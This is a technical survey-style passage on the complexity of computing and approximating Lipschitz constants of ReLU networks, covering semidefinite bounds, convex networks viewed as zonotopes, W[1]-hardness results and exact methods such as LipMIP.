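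formal ℓ1 constant = max over i of max(P_i, N_i),

where P_i is the sum of the positive entries in row i and N_i is the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. One pass over the matrix is enough.

For the network 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), A has rows (2, −1) and (2, 2). The positive entries sum to 2 in the first row and 4 in the second, and the negative entries sum to 1 and 0 in absolute value. The formal constant is the largest of these sums, 4. The gradient at the input (1, 0) is (1, 4), whose largest entry is also 4.

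The other norms are difficult because one pattern has to suit many rows at once. Under ℓ1 perturbations, only the largest entry matters, so each row can have its own best pattern. The true constant is still NP-hard to compute, as Froese and colleagues showed for every ℓp norm, because a row's best pattern may not occur at any input.

The table gives the best ratio for the formal constant at several values of p, together with the limit below which approximation is NP-hard.

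| p | q | Proved ratio | NP-hard below | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | K_G ≤ 1.7799 | K_G ≥ 1.773 | Wang and colleagues; Heilman and colleagues; Raghavendra and Steurer with the Unique Games theorem |
| 10 | 10/9 | 1.744 | 1.523 | Bhattiprolu and colleagues (ratio); Bhattiprolu and colleagues (limit) |
| 4 | 4/3 | 1.649 | 1.440 | Bhattiprolu and colleagues (ratio); Bhattiprolu and colleagues (limit) |
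| 3 | 3/2 | 1.465 | 1.385 | Steinberg (ratio); Bhattiprolu and colleagues (limit) |
| 2 | 2 | √(π/2) ≈ 1.2533 | √(π/2) | Nesterov; Wang and colleagues; Briët and colleagues |
| between 1 and 2 | above 2, finite | grows with network size | every constant | Steinberg (ratio); Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (limit) |
| 1 | ∞ | 1 (exact) | none | direct calculation |

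## Networks with non-negative output weights: when the guarantee covers the true Lipschitz constant

The ratios K_G and √(π/2) compare a semidefinite bound with the formal constant, which can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by any factor. In a two-layer network with no negative output weights, the formal and true constants are equal, so the same ratios hold for the true constant. Such a network is convex because it is a sum of convex functions. Input-convex neural networks like these are used in optimal control, optimal transport and convex optimisation, according to *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026).

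### The network as a maximum over a zonotope

A non-negative output weight can move inside the ReLU, because u_r ReLU(w_r·x) = ReLU(a_r·x) with a_r = u_r w_r. Without biases, the network is

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(a_n·x).

For any number t, ReLU(t) is the maximum of λt over all λ between 0 and 1. The best choice is λ = 1 if t is positive and λ = 0 if t is negative. Each unit has its own λ_r, so the n separate maxima combine into one:

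f(x) = max over λ of (λ₁a₁ + … + λ_n a_n)·x = max over z in Z of z·x.

Here Z is the set of all sums λ₁a₁ + … + λ_n a_n with every λ_r between 0 and 1. It is a zonotope, and the vectors a_r are its generators. The function f is the support function of Z because f(x) is the maximum of z·x over all z in Z.

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana derive the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant from this identity, and their proof works for every ℓp norm. Let R be the largest ℓq norm of any point in Z, where ℓq is the dual norm. For two inputs x and x′, choose z in Z with f(x) = z·x. Since f(x′) is at least z·x′,

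f(x) − f(x′) ≤ z·(x − x′) ≤ R ‖x − x′‖_p,

so the true constant is at most R. Conversely, let z* be a point of Z with norm R. Hölder's inequality is an equality for some input v of ℓp norm 1, which gives f(v) ≥ z*·v = R. Since f(0) = 0, moving the input from 0 to v changes the output by at least R times the distance. The true constant is therefore exactly R.

The formal constant is also R, because allowing fractional entries in y does not change the constant and makes the set of vectors Ay exactly Z.

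The inputs 0 and v lie in the unit ball, so restricting inputs to that ball does not change the Lipschitz constant. The same holds for any smaller ball around the origin, because f(ρv) = ρf(v) for every positive ρ. The proof also shows that R is the largest output of the network over all inputs of norm 1.

Das and colleagues illustrate the zonotope with the network f(x) = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its generators are (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and Z is a hexagon with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). Each corner is the gradient in one of the six regions where the network is linear. The other two of the eight activation patterns never occur, because x₁ + x₂ can't be positive when x₁ and x₂ are both negative, or negative when both are positive. Both patterns give the vector (1, 1), the centre of the hexagon, so including them doesn't increase the formal constant.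 The ℓ2 constant is the length of (2, 2), about 2.83, and the ℓ∞ constant is 4.

The same holds in general, because a norm reaches its maximum over Z at a corner, and every corner is the gradient at some input.

Adding biases does not change the true Lipschitz constant of a convex network. If we multiply an input by a large enough number, the biases become negligible, and the network has the same activation pattern as it would without them. But with biases, the steepest region may be far from the origin. For example, ReLU(x − 1000) has Lipschitz constant 1 but is flat on the unit ball.

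Even one negative output weight can make the formal Lipschitz constant larger than the true one. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), it is twice as large. The proof of equality fails because −ReLU(t) is a minimum over λ instead of a maximum, so the network is a difference of two support functions.

The equality extends to deeper networks if all weights after the first layer are non-negative. Raising the output of any hidden unit then never lowers the network's output, so we can again write every ReLU as a maximum and combine all the maxima into one. The proofs of the ratios do not extend, because the gradient of a deeper network contains products of on/off choices from different layers.

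### What the ratios now guarantee

For convex two-layer networks, the semidefinite bound is at most K_G ≤ 1.7799 times the true ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant and at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.2533 times the true ℓ2 constant. The ratios for other values of p also apply to the true constant. For ℓ1 perturbations, the row sums that give the formal constant also give the true constant exactly.

Unless P = NP, the best ratios a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve for the true constant are also K_G for ℓ∞ and √(π/2) for ℓ2. The hardness results for the formal constant use networks of the form |b₁·x| + … + |b_n·x|, whose output weights all equal 1. These networks are convex, so the same limits apply to their true constants. Under the same assumption, a polynomial-time algorithm can't improve on the semidefinite bound's worst-case ratio by checking which activation patterns occur.

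Rounding an SDP solution also becomes more useful, because it now gives actual inputs that establish a lower bound on the true constant. If rounding produces a pattern y, the gradient vector z = Ay lies in Z whether or not any input has that pattern. Let v be an input of norm 1 with z·v = ‖z‖_q. Then f(v) ≥ ‖z‖_q, and comparing f at 0 and v shows that the true constant is at least ‖z‖_q. For ℓ∞ perturbations, v consists of the signs of the entries of z, and by Krivine's argument ‖z‖₁ averages at least 56.1% of the SDP bound.

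For certification, this guarantee suits a network that classifies by comparing a single score with a threshold. A multi-class classifier compares pairs of outputs, and the difference f_c − f_j usually has output weights of both signs, even if every output is convex.

With a single convex score, a verifier needs a Lipschitz bound only to bound the score from above. Finding the lowest score within a given distance of an input means minimising a convex function, which takes polynomial time, but finding the highest score is hard. Around the origin, the highest score within distance ρ is exactly ρ times the Lipschitz constant.

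### Longest vector sums

The constant R is the optimal value of an older problem, the longest vector sum problem, in which one chooses a subset of the vectors a₁, …, a_n whose sum is as long as possible. Das and colleagues mention its applications in clustering, signal processing and political analysis. Both the problem and the identity for the Lipschitz constant allow any norm, so a verifier could model perturbations that ℓp norms describe badly, such as changes that affect neighbouring pixels together.

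For an arbitrary norm, the best known guarantee depends on the number of inputs d. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio of order √(d/log d). Each run has about log log d rounds. In each round, the algorithm draws a random direction and records a point of the zonotope that lies far out in roughly that direction. It then shortens the generators most closely aligned with the direction and changes coordinates.

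The norm of the longest vector equals its inner product with some fixed direction a. The algorithm isn't given a, but for any fixed a, a single run has probability at least one over a polynomial in d of recording a point z for which a·z is within the stated ratio of its maximum over the zonotope. Enough independent runs therefore find such a point, and so a long vector, with high probability. An upper bound that a verifier derives from these points is correct only with high probability, whereas a semidefinite bound is always correct.

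The ratio is optimal for algorithms whose only access to the norm is testing whether particular points lie in its unit ball. Khot and Naor proved this limit for cubes, and Eisenbrand and colleagues extended it to all full-dimensional zonotopes. The SDPs can achieve constant ratios for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ because they use the formulas for those norms.

Eisenbrand and colleagues also report that Guth and colleagues have improved Steinberg's ratio for ℓp perturbations with p between 1 and 2, lowering its exponent from 25/128 ≈ 0.195 to 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.172.

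### Networks with few inputs

The hardness results above need networks with many inputs. With few inputs, a verifier can simply visit all the corners of the zonotope. A zonotope with n generators in d dimensions has at most

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

corners, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. For fixed d, this number grows as n^(d−1). A convex network with 100 hidden units has at most 9,902 corners if it has three inputs, but it can have about 3.8 trillion if it has ten.

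If a small error is acceptable, the number of candidates need not depend on the number of hidden units. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana describe a scheme for ℓ2 that starts with a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector is within distance h of one of them. For each vector v in the set, the scheme switches on exactly the units with a_r·v > 0, which gives the point z_v of Z with the largest product v·z. It then returns the longest z_v.

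To bound the error, let z* be the longest vector in Z, with length R, and let v be within h of the unit vector z*/R. Then

‖z_v‖₂ ≥ v·z_v ≥ v·z* ≥ R(1 − h²/2).

Setting h² = 2ε/(1 + ε) makes the right-hand side equal to R/(1 + ε). For a network with two inputs, 23 evenly spaced directions are enough for an accuracy of 1%, however many hidden units it has. With ten inputs, a set with the required spacing contains more than 300 million directions.

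In general the running time is (1/ε)^O(d) times a polynomial in the size of the network. Froese and colleagues describe a randomised scheme by Shenmaier that does the same for every norm in time (1 + 2/ε)^d times a polynomial. Das and colleagues credit Cao, Qi and Wang with a deterministic scheme for 1 < p < ∞ whose running time depends on ε only as (1/ε)^((d−1)/2).

### Can the exponent be independent of the number of inputs?

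Visiting all the corners takes about n^(d−1) steps, so each additional input multiplies the work by n. A running time of g(d) · N^c would be much better, where N is the size of the network's description in bits, c is a fixed exponent and g can be any function. For 100 hidden units and ten inputs, n^(d−1) is 10¹⁸, while 2^d · n³ is about a billion. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable, and their class is called FPT.

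At the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, Froese and colleagues asked whether computing the Lipschitz constant of a convex two-layer network is fixed-parameter tractable in d, for p strictly between 1 and infinity. They later proved that, under a standard assumption, the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable for networks with output weights of both signs. Their proof relied on positive and negative weights cancelling, so it left the question open for convex networks.

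In August 2026, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana answered the question for ℓ2 by proving that deciding whether the constant is at least a given number is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in d. NP-complete means that the problem is NP-hard and that a positive answer is easy to check, in this case using a pattern y for which ‖Ay‖₂ is large enough.

W[1]-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). A typical W[1]-hard problem is finding a clique of size k, which is a set of k vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another. Trying every set of k vertices in a graph with n vertices takes about n^k steps, and no known algorithm keeps the exponent of n fixed as k grows. To show that the Lipschitz problem is W[1]-hard, one translates a problem of this kind into a network whose number of inputs depends only on k. An FPT algorithm for the Lipschitz constant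 would then give one for cliques and for every other problem in W[1].

The result therefore assumes that FPT ≠ W[1], which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied it. *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains that if FPT and W[1] were equal, 3SAT would have a subexponential algorithm. Such an algorithm now exists, but it is not known to imply that FPT = W[1], so FPT ≠ W[1] remains a reasonable assumption. The more precise running-time limits in these papers relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis and no longer have a proof.

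### Making a zonotope choose

Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana start from a graph problem in which one must choose one vertex from each of k groups so that certain pairs of the chosen vertices are joined by edges. A pattern graph with k vertices, each with three neighbours, specifies these pairs. Because a zonotope adds its generators independently, there is no obvious way to force the choice of exactly one candidate from each group.

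Their solution is to place the candidates on a circle. For m candidates, take the points

c_j = ((1 − j²)/(1 + j²), 2j/(1 + j²)) for j = 1, …, m.

The points c₁, …, c_m lie on the unit circle and have rational coordinates. Together with their opposites −c_j, they form the corners of a symmetric polygon. This polygon is a zonotope shifted to start at c₁, and its generators are half of its edges: c₂ − c₁, c₃ − c₂, …, −c₁ − c_m. Adding any subset of the generators to c₁ gives a point in the polygon, and only the corners lie on the circle. The longest vectors obtained this way therefore correspond to single candidates, up to sign.

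With three candidates, the points are (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the generators are (−0.6, −0.2), (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.8, −1.6). Six of the eight ways to select generators lead to corners, which have length 1. The other two lead to (−0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.8), which have length 0.82. For m candidates, any selection that does not lead to a corner leads to a point whose squared length is at least 1/(6(m² + 1)²) less than that of a corner.

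Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also label each corner by giving every c_j extra coordinates before they subtract neighbouring points to get the generators. The polygon in the first two coordinates stays the same, but reaching corner c_j now also produces the label of candidate j in the extra coordinates.

The full network has one selector for each vertex and each edge of the pattern. Vertex selectors choose vertices of the large graph, and edge selectors choose its edges. The chosen edges must connect the chosen vertices. To check this, each vertex of the large graph gets its own unit vector as a label. Wherever a pattern vertex meets a pattern edge, both selectors add the label of the vertex they chose to the same two coordinates. The sum of two unit vectors has squared length 4 if they are equal and less otherwise, so the total is largest when all the choices agree.

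The construction scales up the circles so that no gain from the labels can make up for a wrong selection, and it adds one shared coordinate that forces each polygon to start at its c₁. A pattern with k vertices has 3k/2 edges and 3k places where a vertex meets an edge. The selectors use 5k inputs and the label comparisons use 6k, so with the shared coordinate the network has 11k + 1 inputs. Since this number does not depend on the size of the large graph, the problem is W[1]-hard in d.

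### The barrier on accuracy

The same construction also limits how quickly an algorithm can approximate the constant. If the large graph contains the required edges, the square of the ℓ2 constant equals a known number T, and otherwise it is at most T − δ. An approximation with ε = δ/(16T) can tell the two cases apart. Since T and 1/δ are at most polynomial in the size of the graph, so is 1/ε. An algorithm that could achieve every accuracy ε in time g(d) · poly(N, 1/ε) would therefore solve the graph problem in FPT time. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana conclude that no deterministic algorithm of this kind exists unless FPT = W[1].

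This barrier is consistent with the SDP getting within 25.33% in polynomial time for any number of inputs. The barrier applies as ε shrinks towards zero, and an error that size is far too large to distinguish T from T − δ. The barrier also does not rule out an accuracy of 1%, because for any fixed ε the scheme with (1/ε)^O(d) directions is fixed-parameter tractable.

| Goal for the ℓ2 constant | Known running time | Proved limit |
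|---|---|---|
| Exact value | about n^(d−1) | no g(d) · poly(N) unless FPT = W[1] |
| Within a factor of 1 + ε, for every ε | (1/ε)^O(d) · poly(N) | no g(d) · poly(N, 1/ε) unless FPT = W[1] |
| Within √(π/2) ≈ 1.2533 | poly(N) for every d | no smaller fixed ratio in poly(N) for every d unless P = NP |

The barrier also matters only at accuracies far beyond what a verifier needs. Even for a pattern with four vertices and a large graph with only 8 vertices and 12 edges, the formulas in the proof give a network with 45 inputs and require ε to be about 3 × 10⁻³¹. The theorem shows that the exponent of 1/ε must grow with d asymptotically, but not that ordinary networks are hard to bound within a few per cent.

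### Other norms

Das and colleagues extended the W[1]-hardness result to every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity, which answers the COLT question for those norms. They reduce from a version of the clique problem with k groups of vertices, using only 2k inputs for ℓ2. Their proof uses the fact that the Lipschitz constant is the largest output over inputs of norm 1. One set of units makes the output largest at inputs that encode one vertex from each group. A second set, with much smaller weights, increases the output for every pair of chosen vertices that share an edge.

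To move from ℓ2 to another norm, they replace each vector z in the zonotope with a vector twice as long, whose entries are 1 + ηz_i and 1 − ηz_i for a small number η. The sum of the q-th powers of these entries is approximately

2d + q(q − 1)η² ‖z‖₂²,

so the vector with the largest ℓq norm comes from the z with the largest ℓ2 norm.

Several groups reached the result at about the same time, with considerable help from AI. Das and colleagues report that language models found the first versions of their own two proofs in May 2026, and that an automated AI pipeline produced a proof for ℓ2 in July.

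The barrier does not apply to ℓ∞ perturbations. The dual norm is then ℓ1, and ‖z‖₁ is the maximum of t·z over the 2^d sign vectors t. For each t, switching on the units with a_r·t > 0 maximizes t·z, so trying every sign vector gives the exact constant in time 2^d · poly(N). Froese and colleagues proved the same running time for convex networks of any depth, using linear programs instead of this rule, and showed that the ℓ1 constant of such networks can be computed in polynomial time. The ℓ∞ constant is therefore harder to approximate than the ℓ2 constant when there are many inputs, but easier to compute exactly when there are few.

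## General ReLU networks: why the true Lipschitz constant cannot be approximated

In a convex network, some input always produces the steepest combination of hidden units, but this can fail when weights are negative. With two hidden layers, it is then NP-hard to tell whether the true Lipschitz constant is zero, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within any factor unless P = NP. This holds for every ℓp norm. For networks with one hidden layer and negative output weights, it is easy to tell whether the constant is zero, and the known limits on approximation are much weaker.

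### A slope that counts vertices

Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, encoded the maximum independent set problem in the gradient of a three-layer network. The problem is to find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them.

The network has one input x_i for each of the n vertices. A value near 1 means that vertex i belongs to the set, and a value near −1 means that it doesn't. The first hidden layer uses two units per input to clip it to the range from −1 to 1:

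ψ(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) − 1.

The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex. If vertex i has m_i neighbours, its unit applies ReLU to

I_i = ψ(x_i) − (the sum of ψ(x_j) over the neighbours j) − (m_i + 1) + ε,

where ε is a small number such as 1/(n + 2). The ψ terms number m_i + 1, and each contributes at most 1, so I_i is positive only if every one of them contributes more than 1 − ε. Vertex i must then have an input close to 1, and all its neighbours must have inputs close to −1. Two neighbouring vertices can't both meet this condition, so the units that are on always mark an independent set. Conversely, for any independent set, inputs just inside 1 and −1 switch on exactly its units.

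The output is the sum of ReLU(I_i)/(m_i + 1). Each unit that is on adds m_i + 1 entries of size 1/(m_i + 1) to the gradient, with a total ℓ1 norm of 1. These entries never cancel, because vertices in the set receive only positive entries and the others only negative ones. If no input is clipped, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient therefore equals the number of units that are on. Clipping can only lower it. So the true ℓ∞ constant is the size of the largest independent set.

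In a graph of three vertices in a row, with edges from the middle one to both ends, the two ends form the largest independent set. At inputs near (1, −1, 1), the left unit contributes (½, −½, 0) to the gradient and the right unit contributes (0, −½, ½). Their sum is (½, −1, ½), whose ℓ1 norm is 2.

For ℓ1 perturbations, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every unit of the second hidden layer. They give it weight m_i + 1 in unit i and halve the output weights. The gradient's entry for this input is then half the number of units that are on, and no other entry is larger, so the true ℓ1 constant is half the size of the largest independent set.

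Independent set is among the hardest problems to approximate. Johan Håstad proved in 1996 that no polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio of n^(1−c) on graphs with n vertices, for any c > 0, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Ten years later, David Zuckerman proved the same limit assuming only that P ≠ NP. The limit is nearly the strongest possible, since the largest independent set has between 1 and n vertices, so always reporting n gives a ratio of at most n.

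The same limit applies to the true ℓ1 and ℓ∞ constants of three-layer networks with d inputs. No polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of d^(1−c) unless P = NP. Jordan and Dimakis stated their theorem under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but their proof uses only the hardness of independent set.

They also describe d as the size of the network's encoding, and under that definition their proof gives a weaker limit. A graph with only small independent sets must have close to n² edges, up to a constant factor, and every edge needs its own weights, so the number of inputs is only about the square root of the encoding size.

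### No factor at all

A different construction removes the dependence on d. Let g be a two-layer network, and pass its output through one more ReLU to get the three-layer network f(x) = ReLU(g(x)). If g is never positive, f is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. If g is positive at some inputs and not at others, f is not constant, so its Lipschitz constant is positive.

Now suppose an algorithm computes a bound B with L ≤ B ≤ C·L. Whatever the value of C, B is zero if L = 0 and positive if L > 0, so the algorithm would determine whether g is ever positive. Froese and other colleagues had already proved in 2025 that this question is NP-hard for two-layer networks, so no ratio is possible for three-layer networks, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

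Froese and colleagues give a version of the hardness proof in which the network has very few inputs. They start from a graph whose vertices are each given one of k colours, and ask whether it contains a clique with one vertex of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Each vertex gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. Setting an input to a vertex's number selects that vertex.

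For the vertex with number ω, three hidden units produce a narrow spike:

ReLU(8(t − ω) + 1) − ReLU(16(t − ω)) + ReLU(8(t − ω) − 1).

This function of the input t rises to a peak of 1 at t = ω and is zero at any distance of ⅛ or more from ω. Adding the spikes for all vertices of one colour gives a function that is positive only if the input selects one of them. For every pair of colours, a similar function of the sum of the two inputs has a spike at the sum for each edge. Because these sums are all different, the function is positive only if an edge joins the two selected vertices.

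There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 such functions, each between 0 and 1. If the graph has the required clique, they all equal 1 at the input that selects it. If not, then at every input at least one of them is zero, so their total is at most T − 1. Subtracting T − 1 from the total gives a network g whose maximum is 1 if the clique exists and which is never positive otherwise.

With three colours and one vertex of each, numbered 1, 2 and 4, T is 6. If all three edges are present, f(1, 2, 4) = 1. Near this peak, each input can change f at a rate of up to 8 through its vertex spike and up to 4 through each of its two edge spikes, so the true ℓ∞ constant is 3 × 16 = 48. Deleting the edge between the vertices numbered 2 and 4 removes the peak, and the true constant drops to 0.

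This result extends beyond the degenerate case of a network that always outputs zero. To show this, we multiply f by a large number K and add a new input z directly to the output. (Two units per layer are enough to carry z through the network, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).) The ℓ∞ constant is then 1 without the clique and 48K + 1 with it. K can be exponentially large, since writing it down takes only about log K digits. Distinguishing a constant of 1 from an exponentially large one is therefore still NP-hard.

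The biases aren't essential either. Froese and colleagues multiply each bias by an extra input y, or by |y| after the first layer, and show that the resulting network is positive somewhere if and only if the original is. A two-layer network without biases is the difference between the support functions of two zonotopes, one generated by the units with positive output weights and the other by the units with negative ones. The network is nonpositive everywhere if and only if the second zonotope contains the first. For such a network g, deciding whether ReLU(g) has a Lipschitz constant of zero is therefore the same as deciding whether one zonotope contains another.

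Because the number of inputs depends only on k, approximating the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer network within any factor is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. Three-layer networks therefore have no counterpart to the fixed-accuracy schemes for convex networks unless FPT = W[1].

### One input and many layers

A network with a single input and a fixed number of layers is easy to analyse. Its graph is a chain of straight segments whose number is polynomial in the network's width, so a program can check them all. But if the number of layers can grow, the number of segments can grow exponentially.

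Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, used this growth to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of single-input networks to a ratio below 22/21, unless P = NP. They mainly studied optimisation problems from control engineering and used ReLU networks as a step in the proof.

The proof starts from MAX-2SAT. An instance has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂", and the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. The network folds the interval from 0 to 1 with the tent function

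2 ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(2t − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 at t = ½ and falls back to 0 at t = 1. Applying it n times gives a sawtooth with 2^n segments, one for each way of setting the variables.

The network builds a signal for each variable from such sawtooths. The signal is a tent with slopes of ±2^(n+1) on the intervals where the variable is true, and zero elsewhere. All the tents on one interval coincide, so the maximum of two signals computes "or" and is again either that tent or zero. Adding up the clauses gives a tent whose height is the number of clauses satisfied by that interval's setting of the variables. The Lipschitz constant of the network is therefore 2^(n+1) times the largest number of clauses that any setting can satisfy. With two variables, the tents have slopes of ±8, so if the best setting satisfies three clauses, the constant is 24. The limit of 22/21 comes from a theorem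 by Håstad about MAX-2SAT.

Adding one more ReLU makes this limit much stronger. If each of m clauses contains three variables instead of two, and the final unit computes ReLU(total − (m − 1)), the output is zero everywhere unless some setting satisfies all m clauses. Deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-hard, so no approximation factor is achievable for single-input networks either.

The September 2026 version of the paper by Froese and colleagues proves this any-factor result differently, using a network that extracts several choices from the digits of one number. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, the input 472 selects variables 4, 7 and 2. One hidden layer contains a steep step at each of 100, 200, …, 900. Four of these steps lie at or below 472, so their sum is 4, the first digit. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, and the next layer extracts the 7 in the same way. The remaining layers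 check whether the selected variables satisfy a logical formula.

### Why the ratio K_G still holds

The ratio K_G relates the semidefinite bound for two-layer networks to the formal Lipschitz constant, whereas the theorems above concern the true Lipschitz constant. The two constants can be far apart on the networks in the hardness proofs.

Jordan and Dimakis's construction shows this most clearly on two extreme graphs with n vertices. If the graph has no edges, all n vertices form an independent set, and the true and formal ℓ∞ constants are both n. If every pair of vertices has an edge and n ≥ 3, the largest independent set is a single vertex and the true constant is 1, but the formal constant is still n − 2. With all n units of the second hidden layer on, each entry of the gradient gets 1/n from its own vertex and −1/n from each of the n − 1 others. Its absolute value is therefore (n −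 2)/n, and the gradient's ℓ1 norm is n − 2. No other pattern gives a larger norm.

With 100 vertices, adding all the edges reduces the true constant from 100 to 1 but the formal constant only from 100 to 98. Any valid upper bound on the formal constant is therefore at least 98 times the true constant. The pattern that gives 98 requires every input to be close to 1 and close to −1 at the same time.

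In the example with three colours, the formal constant is 96 and the true constant is 48 when all the edges are present. Removing one edge lowers the formal constant to 80 and the true constant to 0.

Once we fix which units are on, the input to every unit is a linear function of x, so a linear program can easily check whether some x gives all these inputs the right signs. But there are exponentially many patterns, and we have to find one that both has a large gradient and is attainable by some x. The formal constant is defined without requiring attainability. For two-layer networks, this leaves the norm problem to which Grothendieck's inequality applies.

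Both three-layer constructions have only positive output weights. Their negative weights lie between the two hidden layers, where they let one part of the network switch off another. Therefore, non-negative output weights alone do not make the true and formal constants equal in deeper networks.

### Two-layer networks with negative output weights

The argument based on zero fails for two-layer networks, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a network is zero everywhere. Each hidden unit bends the function along a hyperplane, and another unit can cancel the bend only if it switches at the same hyperplane. Such units are easy to find, since their weights and biases are proportional. We can also combine them, using

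ReLU(−t) = ReLU(t) − t.

Any group of units with the same hyperplane becomes a single unit plus a linear function.

This step removes the large gaps in the examples from the first section. ReLU(x) − 0.999 ReLU(x) becomes 0.001 ReLU(x), and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) becomes x. It can also show that a network with negative output weights is convex, which is the case if all the combined units have non-negative output weights. The semidefinite bounds then have the same ratios for the true constant as in the previous section. The linear function only changes the extra column of the matrix. For three-layer networks, by contrast, Froese and colleagues showed that deciding convexity is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

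After the units have been combined, a simple bound has a ratio that depends only on the number of units. Suppose n units remain, with gradient contributions a₁, …, a_n, and let c be the gradient of the linear function. Define

g₀ = c + ½(a₁ + … + a_n).

Each gradient of the network equals g₀ plus or minus half of each a_r, so the true constant L satisfies

L ≤ B, where B = ‖g₀‖_q + ½(‖a₁‖_q + … + ‖a_n‖_q).

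To see that B isn't too large, cross the hyperplane of unit r at a point that lies on no other hyperplane. The gradient changes by a_r, and its norm is at most L on both sides, so ‖a_r‖_q ≤ 2L. Next, compare two inputs very far from the origin in opposite directions. Every unit is on at exactly one of them, so the average of the two gradients is g₀, and ‖g₀‖_q ≤ L. Together these inequalities give

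B ≤ (n + 1) L.

The ratio n + 1 holds for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, and computing B takes one pass over the weights. This ratio is a poor guarantee for a network with hundreds of units, but no comparable guarantee exists for three-layer networks.

Methods that bound the formal constant can't improve much on this ratio. Consider a network of 3s units that places s of the vertex spikes side by side along a single input. Its true constant is 8, because no two spikes overlap. Its formal constant is 16s, because the definition allows all the rising units to be on while the units that turn the spikes back down are off. The ratio between the two constants is 2s, or two-thirds of the number of units.

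Convex networks are a special case, so the limits on their ratios also limit how much better another method could do. Unless P = NP, these limits rule out every constant ratio for p strictly between 1 and 2. For ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the gap between the limits and n + 1 appears to be open.

The proof by Froese and colleagues that exact computation is NP-hard does little to close it. The proof adds one input to the sum of spikes from their clique construction, and this input shifts all the others by T times its value. If the graph has the required clique, some gradient has an entry of 8T² for the new input. If not, the constant is at most 8T² − 8. The ratio between the two cases is T²/(T² − 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. It is about 1.029 for k = 3 and 1.0003 for k = 10, so the proof rules out no fixed approximation ratio above 1.

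| Networks | Norms | What is NP-hard for the true constant | What the hard networks use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | ℓ1, ℓ∞ | ratio d^(1−c), for every c > 0 | negative weights between the hidden layers, biases | Jordan and Dimakis |
| Three layers | every ℓp | any ratio | negative weights between the hidden layers; biases optional | Froese and colleagues |
| One input, depth grows with the instance | all equal | ratios below 22/21 | repeated folding, negative weights, biases | Li and colleagues |
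| One input, depth grows with the instance | all equal | any ratio | digit extraction, negative weights, biases | Froese and colleagues |
| Two layers, output weights of both signs | every ℓp | exact value | spikes made of cancelling units, biases | Froese and colleagues |

### Computing the constant exactly

Since no ratio is possible in polynomial time, computing the true constant of a deeper network takes exponential time in the worst case. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists the regions where the network is linear, one layer at a time. Within each region found so far, the units of the next layer switch on or off at hyperplanes, which cut the region into smaller ones. The algorithm uses linear programs to discard the empty pieces. For ℓ layers of width n and d inputs, the running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network. For a three-layer network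 of width 100, the first factor is 10⁸ with two inputs and 10⁴⁰ with ten.

Jordan and Dimakis instead use a mixed-integer programming solver for the search, which optimises a linear function with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Their method, LipMIP, computes the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ constant over a bounded region of inputs. Each hidden unit has a 0-or-1 variable, and linear inequalities force it to match the sign of the unit's input. The relaxation for the formal constant leaves out this link between the patterns and the inputs. Further inequalities in LipMIP express the gradient in terms of the 0-or-1 variables. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a sound upper bound, but without a guaranteed ratio.

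Both the inequalities and ordinary gradient code need care at points where a unit's input is exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and so has slope 1 everywhere. The machine-learning library PyTorch uses 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at x = 0. Gradient samples taken at such points can therefore exceed the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that LipMIP is exact for networks in general position, where the switching surfaces of different units meet only as randomly placed surfaces would. The weights and biases that violate this condition form a set of measure zero.

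A tiny change in a bias can put a network in general position, but it can also change the network's true Lipschitz constant. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has constant 1. If we replace the first term with ReLU(x + δ), both units are active and the slope is 2 for x between −δ and 0, however small δ > 0 is.

### What the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

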